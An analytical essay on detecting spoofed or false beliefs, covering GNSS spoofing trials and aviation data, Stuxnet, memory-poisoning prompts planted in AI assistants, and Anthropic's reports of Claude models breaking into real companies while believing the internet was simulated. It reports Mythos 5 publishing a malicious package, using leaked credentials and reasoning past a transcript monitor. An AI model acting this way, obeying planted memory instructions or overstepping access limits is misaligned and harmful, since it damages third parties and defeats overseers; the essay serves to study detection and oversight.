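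Each September, researchers gather in Bleik, Norway, for Jammertest, where the organizers broadcast jamming and spoofing signals on a known schedule. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes a monitor tested at the 2024 event. Its designers set the alarm limits using only data from Stanford University, which kept them from tuning the limits to the test attacks. The spoofing that day rebroadcast real satellite signals, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the monitor would detect a carefully planned drift.

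*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) reports a gradual over-the-air attack at a test site in Kista, Sweden. The false position began very close to the true one and moved about 150 meters away in roughly 10 minutes, without jamming. The receiver had just started up, so the attackers did not have to take over one that was already tracking real satellites.

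*Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that spoofing a phone had a high success rate when the researchers jammed it first, but that they struggled to take it over smoothly without jamming. The smooth takeover, which is the hardest attack for a filter to detect, may therefore also be hard to start. The experiments also exposed a weakness in checking one source against another. When the researchers added false cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth data, the position calculated from those networks also moved toward the spoofed path.

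The innovation test also has trouble with genuine signals. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a trial on three phones in which the innovations reliably exceeded the limit under strong spoofing, but also grew when genuine signals were weak or reflected, as they often are among tall buildings. For cars, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites research showing that systems with several kinds of sensor can still miss spoofing that fits the vehicle's normal motion.

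### False positions in flight

Aircraft provide the clearest evidence that spoofing misleads systems in everyday use. AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (March 2024) reported a warning from OpsGroup, an association of people who fly and plan international flights, that "most aircraft are incapable of detecting the ruse". Some aircraft had drifted off course without their crews noticing, in the worst cases toward hostile airspace. Other crews had lost all onboard navigation and needed air traffic controllers to guide them.

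OpsGroup also listed failures of inertial systems among the effects. Honeywell Aerospace, which makes such systems, says that spoofing does not affect pure inertial data. But an aircraft's flight management computer normally uses GPS or a blend of GPS and inertial data, so its position can follow the false signal. Honeywell says that pilots then receive an alert about the discrepancy. The airline association IATA, however, warns in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that false positions sometimes appear without any cockpit warning. Each account may be accurate for some aircraft because equipment differs, although Honeywell also has a commercial interest in defending its products.

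Pilots can sometimes recognize GPS spoofing from other instruments. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* lists a wrong wind reading among the signs. The aircraft calculates wind by comparing its movement over the ground, measured by GPS, with its movement through the air, derived from airspeed and heading. If the spoofed signal adds 50 knots of movement over the ground, the computer reports an extra 50 knots of wind. Other signs include sudden jumps on the map and unexpected commands from the autopilot. A crew can also check the aircraft's position against ground-based radio beacons or ask air traffic control to confirm it.

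Data on lost GPS signals are much better than data on false ones. IATA's program for sharing flight data recorded 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Aircraft record the losses automatically, so these figures do not depend on crews filing reports. But they can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can have a strong signal the whole time. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

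Data on spoofing trends currently come largely from incident reports. According to IATA (2026), reported spoofing incidents rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, while reported jamming rose by 67%. Over the same period, the automatically recorded rate of GPS loss rose by 43%. Some of the increase in reports may be due to crews becoming better at recognizing interference or more willing to report it, although the reports and the recordings count different things and the number of flights also grew.

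### Stuxnet's normal readings

Stuxnet deceived the operators of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz more completely, replaying normal readings so that their monitors showed nothing unusual. The broken centrifuges were evidence that something was wrong, but this type also failed often for ordinary reasons.

A Belarusian antivirus company, not the plant's own monitoring, discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. Analysts then took the worm's code apart, so its capabilities are very well documented. Its actual effects are less well documented because Iran has not published the plant's logs, and outside estimates of the damage rely heavily on international inspectors' counts of centrifuges.

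### Planted memories in AI assistants

Companies have begun trying to plant favorable beliefs in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to change what an assistant remembers. The companies hid these prompts behind links and buttons that offered to summarize a page. Each prompt also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

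Microsoft counted only attempts, so its figure does not show how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether any later answer changed. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviors. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical.

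The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary. It gives the number of companies as more than 50, which is apparently the number of prompts. A researcher who used only the database would overstate the number of companies by more than half.

Demonstrations provide better evidence that a planted memory can change a real product's later behavior. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an instruction planted in ChatGPT's memory could make the app send later conversations to an outside server, and OpenAI then closed that route. The Gemini memory attack on OWASP's list was also a researcher's demonstration. Like the laboratory attacks on agents' memories, these cases show that the attack can work, but not how often it has harmed anyone.

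### Models that treated the internet as a simulation

An agent can also act on a false belief that no attacker planted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. The people running the test, whom the model had good reason to trust, told it in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

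In September, Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped |
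| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its computing budget |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model generally described the internet as simulated in its written reasoning.

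Anthropic later showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. The internal research model showed a similar but smaller bias while testing whether the internet was real. It classified 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

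Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But for the internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only when the transcript included the model's remarks about the harm it had caused. An operator may therefore need to run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

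It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 held the belief it expressed. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had believed it was in a simulation, but in September the company said it should not have relied on the model's statements alone. In one experiment, researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the systems were real. The model then said they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. The model's drive to finish the task may therefore have guided its actions more than its stated belief did.

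### A belief that fails to change

A detector that flags large belief changes will not catch an agent that ignores evidence. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent clues that are each three times as likely if it is working on real systems. Bayes' rule would make it 99.8% sure that the systems are real. If the agent instead treats each clue as equally likely either way, its belief stays at 99% and the Bayesian surprise is zero every time. The detector would be more likely to raise an alarm if the agent reasoned correctly, because the fifth clue alone would raise the probability that the systems are real from 45% to 71%.

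Checking whether observations are improbable under the agent's own model may not help either. An agent that believes it is using a perfect replica of the internet expects to see everything the real internet would show, so nothing it finds is surprising. Its mistake is to give the replica too high a prior probability, since someone would have had to build it in extraordinary detail for a single exercise.

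A detector for this fault needs an independent estimate of how much the belief should have changed. Anthropic's separate copies of the model provide one, since they judged the same evidence without the history that had biased the original. The method would produce false alarms, because security exercises often contain realistic details that a fresh copy could mistake for signs of a real system.

Asking the agent directly may reveal changes that its reasoning does not. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged the possibility soon after the model chose its plan. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. An operator who asked this regularly could have seen the answers become less accurate. However,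 the answers depended on how the question was worded. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

### Attacks that nobody detected

These incident counts can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many attacks there were in total. Microsoft's 50 prompts would mean a detection rate of 100% if the traffic it examined contained 50 such prompts, and 1% if it contained 5,000. Well-hidden attacks are also less likely to be recorded, so incident reports will tend to make detectors look better than they are.

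Estimates of GPS interference can give very different impressions of its scale. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate workgroup estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The two figures may not conflict, because one event can affect many flights.

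Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. In that search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so it might have missed another incident if the transcript contained reasoning as persuasive as Mythos 5's.

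Measuring a detection rate requires a count of attacks that does not depend on the detector. The organizers of Jammertest have such a count because they choose the transmissions themselves, but a rate measured there applies only to the kinds of attack they broadcast.
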